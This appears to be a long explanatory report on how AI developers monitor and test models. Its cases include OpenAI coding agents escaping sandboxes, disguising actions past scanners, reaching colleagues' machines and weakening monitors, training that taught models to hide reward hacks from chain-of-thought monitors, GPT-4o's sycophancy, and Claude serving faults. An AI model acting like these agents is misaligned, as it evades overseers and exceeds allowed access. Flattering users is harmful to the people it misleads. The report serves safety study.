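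Reading whole sessions takes much more computation than judging each action alone. In a session of 1,000 actions, a monitor that judges each action alone reads 1,000 actions. If it instead rereads everything so far after every action, it reads about 500,000. Checking after every 50 actions cuts that to 10,500, but lets up to 50 actions go by before each check. Summaries and stored intermediate results can reduce the computation, but a summary can leave out an important detail.

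OpenAI's system as of October 2026 reflects this compromise. According to NDTV Profit, an AI reviewer checks internal coding agents at the end of each turn and whenever they summarise their earlier work. A separate investigating agent can read transcripts across several context windows. A turn may last for hours, and OpenAI was moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. The model in the speedrun took an hour to find a way out, so a check on that schedule would have happened during its search.

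### What OpenAI rebuilt

OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into adversarial tests. It also trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, partly by teaching it to remember instructions on long runs. A new monitor checks the session as it develops for signs that the model is getting round a user's constraint or a safety boundary. Users can now inspect long sessions more easily and see where the monitor intervened.

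The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. A filter that only blocks the action lets the model try again. Mowshowitz accepts that pausing is a real gain, since a model with only one or two attempts per session is much less likely to find the hole.

The arrangement leaves the decision to the person whose work has just stopped. That person knows best what the task requires, but may want the result badly enough to dismiss the warning, and may not be able to tell a harmless workaround from a security breach.

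### What the new safeguards caught and missed

To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged all the misaligned actions they missed to be of low severity.

OpenAI does not say how many situations it replayed, how many actions the safeguards caught or how many false alarms they raised. If there were few serious cases, even a perfect score would leave the true recall uncertain. For example, if there were 20 serious actions (a hypothetical figure) and the safeguards caught them all, their true recall could still be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level. OpenAI also cautions that the model does not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed environments are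 imperfect.

OpenAI describes three of the misses:

- The model started a second coding agent with its permission checks switched off, although it could have done the job with them on.
- After noticing that a resource had disappeared, the model logged in to other machines belonging to the employee it was working for. It also tried to reach machines belonging to other employees, without a good reason, and failed.
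- When its commands kept hanging, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out before it ran.

OpenAI does not explain its grading scale. The last two cases look mild partly because the attempts failed. Judged by what the model attempted, trying to reach colleagues' machines without a reason is not far from the conduct that led OpenAI to withdraw the model. The attempt to end every process is easier to excuse, because it would have affected only one machine and an impatient engineer might do the same.

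OpenAI says the first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative and that it has since tuned them to interrupt less without weakening them. It does not say whether it repeated the replay after the tuning. If it did not, the published result comes from a stricter system than the one now running.

OpenAI also reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it restored access. On the same day, its responders connected the company's agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in does not contradict the report, because it came from evaluations outside this monitored use. OpenAI has not said whether the research model behind most of the break-in was the one it had withdrawn.

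### Do known failures predict unknown ones?

A test built from past failures, like OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, is best at showing whether the same failure would get through again. It could also indicate how well the safeguards would catch new failures, if they respond to what the incidents have in common. OpenAI's monitor might do so, because it looks for any attempt to get round a constraint, not just one particular trick. OpenAI also says that behaviour in actual use became safer when it improved results on tests derived from incidents, but it gives no measurements.

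The misses suggest a limit to that generality. OpenAI's description does not indicate that anyone had told the model to keep away from other machines or to leave its processes alone. A monitor that looks for broken constraints will do worst on actions that nobody thought to forbid, and new kinds of misbehaviour will probably include many such actions. A more demanding test would be to build the safeguards without using one type of incident, then see whether they catch it. OpenAI does not report such a test.

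OpenAI's other methods for finding unfamiliar behaviour have limits that matter especially for long sessions. One method, Deployment Simulation, uses data from real usage to estimate how a model will behave after release. OpenAI says it cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a long session runs to 1,000 messages, behaviour at that threshold would occur about once in every 200 sessions.

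In related work, OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection of older chatbot conversations, to predict how its models would fail. The predictions were good overall but weakest for technical and agentic misbehaviour, where use has changed most since those conversations.

Another approach searches real conversations for signs that a model has let its user down. OpenAI presents it as a way to find "unknown unknowns" that appear only when people use models in the full range of real situations. However, it relies on users' reactions, and someone who leaves an agent running overnight provides very few.

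OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it pairs tests with a small, monitored release that it can reverse. By that standard the procedure worked, because limited use by staff exposed the model's failures and OpenAI then withdrew it.

### Praise for the withdrawal and doubts about the repair

Several people, including some OpenAI employees, praised that decision. One employee, who posts as roon, thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a well-loved system even though doing so slowed its work. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said that such problems call for careful measurement and transparency, not alarmism or complacency. Mowshowitz, who does not work there, called the report candid and commended OpenAI for pausing the system and publishing it.

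Mowshowitz objects to OpenAI restoring access to the model with better monitoring, arguing that it still puts finishing the task above following its instructions. In this view, each fix removes one visible failure but leaves that priority in place, and later models become more skilled at acting on it. Mowshowitz also complains that OpenAI never explains why the old monitoring system failed to catch the behaviour in time, which leaves little reason to expect the new one to catch the next unexpected behaviour.

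The two incidents support the doubt about motive. Forgetting an instruction might explain why the model posted to GitHub instead of Slack, but not why it spent an hour looking for a hole in the sandbox or used a disguise that it described as a way past the scanner. OpenAI gave better memory as only one example of its retraining, so it may have addressed the motive in ways it did not describe. But it did not publish how often the retrained model still tried to get round its limits, which would do the most to settle the dispute.

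Later events support the critics, though they involve other models. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it needed to balance the model's increased persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI did find this problem before customers had the model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the company disclosed in October that two of its coding agents had weakened misalignment monitoring during ordinary engineering work, and that no safeguard automatically stopped either run.

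## Training that changed the reasoning monitors read

In both OpenAI cases, people learned a great deal because the agents' chains of thought were frank. Training can make them less frank. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that some of their training had scored models on reasoning the companies had meant to leave ungraded.

### Why developers read the reasoning but do not grade it

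RL normally rewards a model for its answer or for finishing a task, and leaves the reasoning unscored. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and several other organisations, explains that this makes the reasoning worth reading because training shapes it only indirectly, through its contribution to a good final answer. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training would punish in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

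*Monitorability* is how well a reader can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing and why. In an early demonstration in March 2025, OpenAI gave an agent a partly written code repository and required it to make all the automated tests pass. A monitor built by prompting the older model GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning, actions and output. It was very good at catching the agent's attempts to subvert the tests, and much better than a monitor that saw only actions and output. This kind of cheating is *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend. During training the agent found two hacks that worked in nearly every environment.

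A model's written reasoning can be useful to monitors even when it is incomplete. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, concede that models often leave things out, but say this happens mostly on easy tasks, which a model could do without writing anything. Hard tasks require long reasoning, and the model has to write much of it out. They expect the most worrying kinds of misbehaviour to be hard in this way.

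OpenAI also tried penalising the agent for thoughts about cheating, and the agent learned to hide its intent. An agent can avoid such a penalty by no longer cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. If the cheat still passes the tests, cheating silently gets a higher reward than failing honestly, so training reinforces it.

This is the reason for the rule against grading reasoning. Google's version, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar rule and reports two exceptions. Filters with access to reasoning had screened some training data from earlier models, and a technical error had given reward code access to reasoning.

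The companies rely on models' written reasoning to different degrees. Google calls monitoring it one of its most effective techniques, whereas Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of how it reasons. Anthropic makes the narrower claim that if a topic is missing from the written reasoning, the model is probably not working through it in many steps, because it would need the text to do so.

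### What a stray penalty did in a small Google run

Google published the clearest measurements in October 2026, alongside its model Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The run was separate from Argon's own training. Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes it as a small existing run that was "not part of any production model".

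The report gives three figures, and each counts something different.

| What Google counted | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| How often the model used terms related to hacking | Down 61%, relative to the start |
| How often solutions had features associated with reward hacking | Up 26%, relative to the start |
| Share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

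The 61% fall reflects a change in vocabulary. Anyone tracking only that figure would have concluded that the penalty was working, although the solutions contained more signs of cheating than before. The third figure is a share of the hacks, so it could rise even if the total number of hacks fell, but here the total seems to have risen too.

The last two rows can be combined in a rough calculation. Of every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were mentioned. If hacks grew in line with the telltale features, to 126, and 36.4% of them were silent, there would be 46 silent hacks and 80 that the model still mentioned. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. These numbers are approximate because the features are an imperfect stand-in for a count of hacks. But they suggest that the drop in vocabulary overstated how much of the cheating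 the model had stopped mentioning, since a model can mention a hack in fewer or milder words.

Google also had a comparable run from after it stopped exposing the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra cheating, because models often find more hacks as RL goes on, whether or not anyone grades their reasoning.

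Google could measure the share of hacks left out of the reasoning only because it could recognise hacks from the solutions themselves.

### OpenAI's graders and the scan that found them

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that *graders* had read the chain of thought in some of the RL training of released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Graders are language models that read the record of an agent's work and give it a score that feeds into its reward.

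OpenAI found this with a system it had built to detect automatically when training grades reasoning. It ran the system over past training runs as well as using it to guard new ones. The affected models were already finished when it found the problem. At most about 1.5% of trajectories were exposed, though it is unclear whether that is a share of all the RL training or only of the part in which the fault occurred.

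OpenAI argued from several kinds of evidence that the exposure had probably done no substantial damage. Its tests of monitorability showed no clear loss in the affected models. It also compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different prompts, so seeing the reasoning seemed to change few scores. Finally, OpenAI's researchers deliberately graded reasoning in experiments to find out how much such grading it takes to change how a model writes. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the training of any affected released model had, and the amounts of RL they tried did not change the properties of the reasoning that they examined.

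OpenAI tests whether a model can control its reasoning when told to, for instance by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its thoughts. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking managed this 0.3% of the time in reasoning 10,000 characters long. That makes deliberate concealment unlikely. It offers less reassurance about the effects of training, which can give a model a habit of leaving something out even if the model can't do so on request.

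### What the outside reviewers still doubted

OpenAI showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood Research and revised it in response to the group's criticisms. An earlier Redwood post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure, partly because the models described their intentions to misbehave so openly.

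Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that news of the exposure had added about releasing the affected models. The remaining doubts are mostly about effects too small or rare for OpenAI's tests to detect.

A comparison of graders could easily miss a small effect. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree on 3% of cases anyway, which would hide another 1% of cases in which seeing the reasoning changed the score. A 1% effect on 1.5% of the training is only 0.015% of the total, but Redwood guessed that the RL run might have involved ten trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). On that guess, the exposure would amount to training on 1.5 billion tokens with only the reasoning graded, which is more than almost any published study of the subject has used.

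This estimate assumes that only the total pressure matters, not whether it was spread thinly or concentrated, and that the effect on scores was the largest the test could have missed. Redwood thought a smaller effect was quite likely. OpenAI knows how much RL it ran but considers the figure commercially sensitive, so outsiders can only guess at it.

OpenAI's own experiments partly answer the point about scale, but they don't show whether all features of reasoning respond at the same speed. The researchers looked at features such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Redwood was more concerned about rare remarks that reveal a bad aim, such as a wish for power, and put the chance that training had suppressed these at around 3%. If a model mentioned such an aim in one transcript in a thousand and then stopped, its scores on every monitorability test might not change.

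Such a model would probably still reveal any harmful attempt, since it would have to plan the attempt in writing. But the company would lose the early warning that the model had a bad aim. Later models could also learn to leave such aims out of their written reasoning, because developers train them partly on the output of earlier ones.

Redwood found the analysis reasonable if one gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt on points it did not document, and unconvincing if one assumes the worst. Redwood also warned against focusing only on this one error. Rewarding a model's output can also change how it reasons, and that pressure applies throughout training.

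### Anthropic's repeated exposures

Anthropic made a larger error, which gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the RL episodes in Mythos Preview's training. The affected episodes came from tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

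Anthropic disclosed this in April 2026 without explaining how the error was discovered. The error had lasted a long time. Redwood points out that Anthropic had already caught another, much smaller leak in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. So the company knew that reasoning could reach its reward signals and still missed a far bigger leak in the same model. In a third case, involving the older Claude Opus 4, Redwood attributes the exposure to unclear priorities within Anthropic about whether to avoid it.

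Redwood speculates that many teams were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for exposed reasoning. It suggests that reading 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have found the fault. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance that 100 random ones would include at least one faulty episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. At OpenAI's 1.5% the chance would be 78%, and at 0.01% it would be only 1%. The reader would also have to know that reasoning should not be there.

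Redwood also proposes an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a finished episode and recomputes the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, some part of the reward code is responding to the reasoning. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

Commenters on the Alignment Forum copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* disagreed about whether the exposure changed anything. One argued that it could not have mattered much, because a score for an office task depends on whether the model finished the task, not on what it thought. Another replied that a reward model judging a whole transcript would naturally mark down a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic says the reasoning reached both ordinary code and preference models, which are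 trained to judge quality. This supports the second view in some cases, but a script that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total would ignore the reasoning even if it received it. Anthropic has not given the split between the two kinds of grader.

Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason or keep secrets without showing it. In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it was not hiding a code in its choice of words. But the test cannot detect omissions, because a paraphrase also leaves out whatever the original reasoning left out.

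According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, researchers who examined Mythos Preview's internal activity found that it suspected a test in about 29% of behavioural-test transcripts without writing this down. Nobody has shown that the training error caused this omission. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents are not the main reason. In his account, Anthropic's models do not sharply separate reasoning from output, so training that polishes the output also polishes the reasoning.

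The problem continued after the April disclosure. Anthropic's August risk report covers events up to 15 July 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The investor news service Webull reports that in it Anthropic estimates leaks in 2.7% of episodes for two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and calls this a lower bound. New controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%. Confirming that with 95% confidence by reading samples would take about 3,000 random episodes with no leaks, so an automatic check is more practical.

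### The three accidents compared

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the fault entered | A penalty for shortcuts also reached the reasoning | Graders received records that included the reasoning | Reward code, and sometimes preference models, could see the reasoning |
| How far it spread | One small run, outside production | At most about 1.5% of trajectories, in several released models | About 8% of RL episodes for Mythos Preview; also Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
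| How it came to light | Google has published an analysis of the run, made afterwards | An automated scan of past runs | Not explained in the April disclosure |
| Evidence of harm sought | Counts of silent hacks, and a comparison run without exposure | Monitorability tests, comparisons of graders, deliberate grading experiments | General tests of hidden reasoning and secret-keeping |

Google's result shows that the damage can be measurable, and that the obvious indicator can improve while it happens. It does not show that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were damaged equally. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so any mention of one in the reasoning could reduce the model's reward. Most of the scores from OpenAI's graders and Anthropic's reward code may have had little to do with what the model admitted.

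Of the three, OpenAI looked hardest for harm in models that people use, and its results are the most reassuring, though they are limited by what its monitorability tests measure. In two earlier training runs that OpenAI's researchers tracked, monitorability held up on average, but the model's chain of thought became shorter and harder to monitor on some tasks it could do with less reasoning. An average score can therefore hide losses on particular tasks.

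Anthropic had the largest exposure in production but reported the least evidence about its effects. In Anthropic's defence, Redwood notes that the company's risk assessment does not rely heavily on reading models' reasoning, and that the company is probably more careful with the measures it does rely on.

### Full coverage of a less informative record

None of these faults would lower a coverage figure. Suppose a company runs a monitor on every transcript, and the monitor catches 90% of the hacks that a model mentions in its reasoning and none of the others. If the model mentioned the same share of its hacks as at the start of Google's run, the monitor's recall would be 80%. With the share from the end of the run, recall would be 57%, even though the monitor was unchanged and still read everything. On the rough count above, the monitor would also raise about 10% fewer correct flags while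 the model cheated 26% more, so people watching the number of flags would see an apparent improvement.

OpenAI has widely extended its chain-of-thought monitoring since the Hugging Face incident, which makes it more important that the reasoning remains informative. OpenAI treats this monitoring as one layer among several, alongside safety training, behavioural tests and automated code review. Examining what the model did, as Google's analysis of solutions did, can reveal how much the reasoning has stopped disclosing, whereas two monitors that depend on the reasoning would both miss what it leaves out.

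Even if developers prevented accidental grading, a model's reasoning could become less informative for other reasons. Anthropic traces one indirect influence to its practice of training each new model partly on transcripts from its predecessors, because some early models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Another possible cause is a common training penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so anyway. The reasoning of the model trained without the penalty matched its behaviour, while that of the model trained with it did not. With only two runs, the result is a reason to investigate the penalty but weak evidence of its effect.

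Developers may also fail to measure a model's control over its reasoning until after release. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can shape its reasoning when instructed to better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist. According to Mowshowitz, its successor, Argon, can often defeat a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but it then performs worse on hard tasks.

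## GPT-4o in April 2025: release tests that did not measure flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it more prone to *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Researchers had described this fault years earlier, but OpenAI, like Google with Gemini 3.1 Pro, lacked a relevant test.

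The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May after the company had withdrawn the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter statement, put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million.

### What each release check could show

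OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to a model's training separately, then combine them into a single candidate. In April 2025 a candidate went through four kinds of check before release.

In *offline evaluations*, OpenAI scored the model's answers to fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. These tests can show that a model has become worse in one of those areas, but they did not measure sycophancy, and a model can do well on neutral questions yet abandon its answers under pressure. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one version of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, standing instructions to put accuracy first and another version instructions to put agreement first. Both scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge benchmark. On another benchmark, where the user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the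 accuracy-first version finished with 81.9% correct and the agreement-first version with 8.7%.

Staff who design the model's behaviour also spent a lot of time talking to each candidate, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". These conversations let staff notice faults that nobody had thought to list. But they produced impressions rather than scores, and a small group of specialists can't represent everyone who uses a chatbot.

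Safety evaluations could block a release. They mostly tested for harm by malicious users and checked the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A model could pass them and still encourage someone to quit a job, because a person seeking that encouragement is not malicious. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those results mainly to track progress.

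Finally, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their responses with those of users on the old one. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Only this stage involved ordinary users asking their own questions. It could show whether they liked the answers, but not whether the answers were true or helped them.

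### How separate improvements combined

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The relative weights of these signals shape what the model learns.

The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

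Testing each change separately can miss this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 5 points below a frank one, and three new changes each favour the flattering answer by 2 points. Any one change leaves the frank answer 3 points ahead, so the model still learns to be frank, but all three together put the flattering answer 1 point ahead, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

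OpenAI has not published the real weights it used in training, and it wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the teams that examined the model concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Both accounts can be right if user ratings were the largest of several influences that made the model more flattering.

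### Approval as a proxy for a good answer

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a proxy measure. They are easy to collect and usually informative, since a thumbs-down normally means that something went wrong. But users give them before they can find out whether the advice was sound.

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot to judge their business plans, of which 60 are sound and 40 are flawed. Eight in ten people give a thumbs-up when the chatbot praises their plan, and four in ten do when it criticises the plan. The old model praises the sound plans and criticises the flawed ones. The new model also praises 30 of the flawed plans.

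| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verdicts | 100 | 70 |
| Plans praised | 60 | 90 |
| Thumbs-up ratings | 64 | 76 |
| Thumbs-up ratings left if misled users withdrew theirs | 64 | 52 |

Approval rises by 12 points while honesty falls by 30. The bottom row is closer to what a company would want to know, but the company would learn it too late, because people may take months to find out that a plan was flawed. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would help with the business plans, but less with someone whom a chatbot had talked into ending a friendship, because that person might always be satisfied with the advice.

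A larger A/B test would only have measured the same approval more precisely. The test was also not an independent check on the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings to decide whether it was better.

### Testers' doubts against favourable numbers

Staff called the winning candidate HH. Users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. By then the return rate had become an important measure for the product team. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

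OpenAI agrees that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but writes that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts do not necessarily contradict each other, because an informal discussion might not count as a finding of the official test, but they suggest different fixes. A proper sycophancy test would have identified the problem if the testers could not, but if they had identified it and were overruled, the test would have helped only if a bad result could stop the launch.

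OpenAI says it weighed positive evaluations and A/B results against the subjective flags of a few expert testers. It launched because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The offline evaluations did not cover flattery and the A/B test rewarded it, so neither contradicted the testers. The testers' impressions were OpenAI's only evidence on the question Model Behavior had raised.

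### Release, recognition and rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model answered that it had potential. Anyone at OpenAI could have run this kind of informal sycophancy test before the launch.

OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

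This gives a detection delay of about three days, which is short for a fault that no release test covered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found signs that the problem had started earlier. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for psychological distress, so the company could not see how common such exchanges were.

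The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI called its behaviour more balanced, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test is poorly suited to catching this kind of drift because it compares a candidate with the model already in use. If each update is slightly more flattering than the last and users slightly prefer it, every test will favour the update.

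GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and by October 2026 OpenAI faced at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. These cases do not establish that the chatbot caused the harm. Few can involve only the April update, which was live for just a few days.

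### Sycophancy becomes a release test

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality faults, as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on proxy measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to add a sycophancy evaluation to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

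OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring sycophancy in conversations that resemble real use and using the score as a reward signal. In offline tests, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. OpenAI also measured sycophancy directly in early A/B tests, which it had not done in April, and found it was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying users.

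The model may have learned only to satisfy the scorer, as in Google's run with the stray penalty. OpenAI does not say whether the same scorer supplied the rewards and produced the results. Outside studies make it more likely that the improvement is real. According to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal report, researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

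OpenAI still let usage guide its decisions. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Flattery in the models of 2026

Other companies' AI systems flatter users too. A Stanford-led study published in *Science* in March 2026 found that 11 leading AI systems endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. Part of the study used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that they had, the AI systems still sided with them 51% of the time, KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) reports. In experiments with about 2,400 people,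 those who talked to an over-affirming chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, and they trusted the flattering chatbot more.

Naveed and Fain tested what approval ratings detect by having 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one version of their model. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the agreement-first version. The agreement-first version's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the unmodified model, although the unmodified model had kept 59.6% of its answers correct under pressure and the agreement-first version only 8.7%. A company relying on these ratings would have scored the most accurate model lower and had no warning about the least accurate.

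The accuracy figures come from benchmarks, not from the conversations that people rated. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed small differences. Naveed and Fain could not separate people's dislike of disagreement from their dislike of its tone. The *Science* researchers tried to do this by keeping the content of the answers the same and making the delivery more neutral. The more neutral delivery made no difference.

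An average rate can also hide where sycophancy is concentrated. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a classifier on roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked for personal advice. The classifier labelled 9% of them sycophantic overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the drop came from that training. Correcting sycophancy can also go too far. When Anthropic reported markedly less sycophancy in its Sonnet 5 model in June 2026, it added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, the opposite fault.

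### Could a list of tests have been long enough?

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI argued that no one can predict every problem and that real use will sometimes reveal what evaluations miss, especially subtle changes of tone. The general claim is hard to dispute. The long-running agents had surprised the company in the same way, and Anthropic's benchmarks have missed faults in a live service. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

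Sycophancy was largely foreseeable, though. A researcher had identified the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI had discussed it in connection with GPT-4o, discouraged it in the Model Spec, and begun research on related problems such as emotional reliance. The A/B test could also have revealed the fault in real use, but OpenAI collected users' ratings without measuring how sycophantic the answers were.

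The defence better fits a change in how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice to an extent not seen a year earlier, and tests written for the older pattern of use would have missed much of what mattered. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) reports that, according to an internal OpenAI document, requests for life advice made up about 15% of conversations by late 2026, and nearly half of them were about conflicts with other people. The company's model behaviour group had found that ChatGPT could inflame users' emotions and gave firm answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a partner will love them again. OpenAI says it has built a test with mental health experts to check how new versions handle difficult questions about relationships.

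## Claude in 2025 and 2026: quality checks that missed faults users noticed

A chatbot can get worse even if nobody retrains it. A layer of software between the trained model and its users picks a server for each request, runs the calculation on that server's chips and turns the result into text. In August and September 2025, three faults in this layer degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late that month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, explains the causes.

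### Three faults in one month

On 5 August, Anthropic's system began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version with a much longer context window. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers, which misrouted more requests. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

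The other two faults came from changes that Anthropic made on 25 and 26 August to servers running on TPUs, Google's AI chips. To write each token, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks from the most likely ones. One change was a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. As a result, some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

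The other change exposed a fault in the *compiler*, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. A shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround that unintentionally hid the compiler fault. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause.

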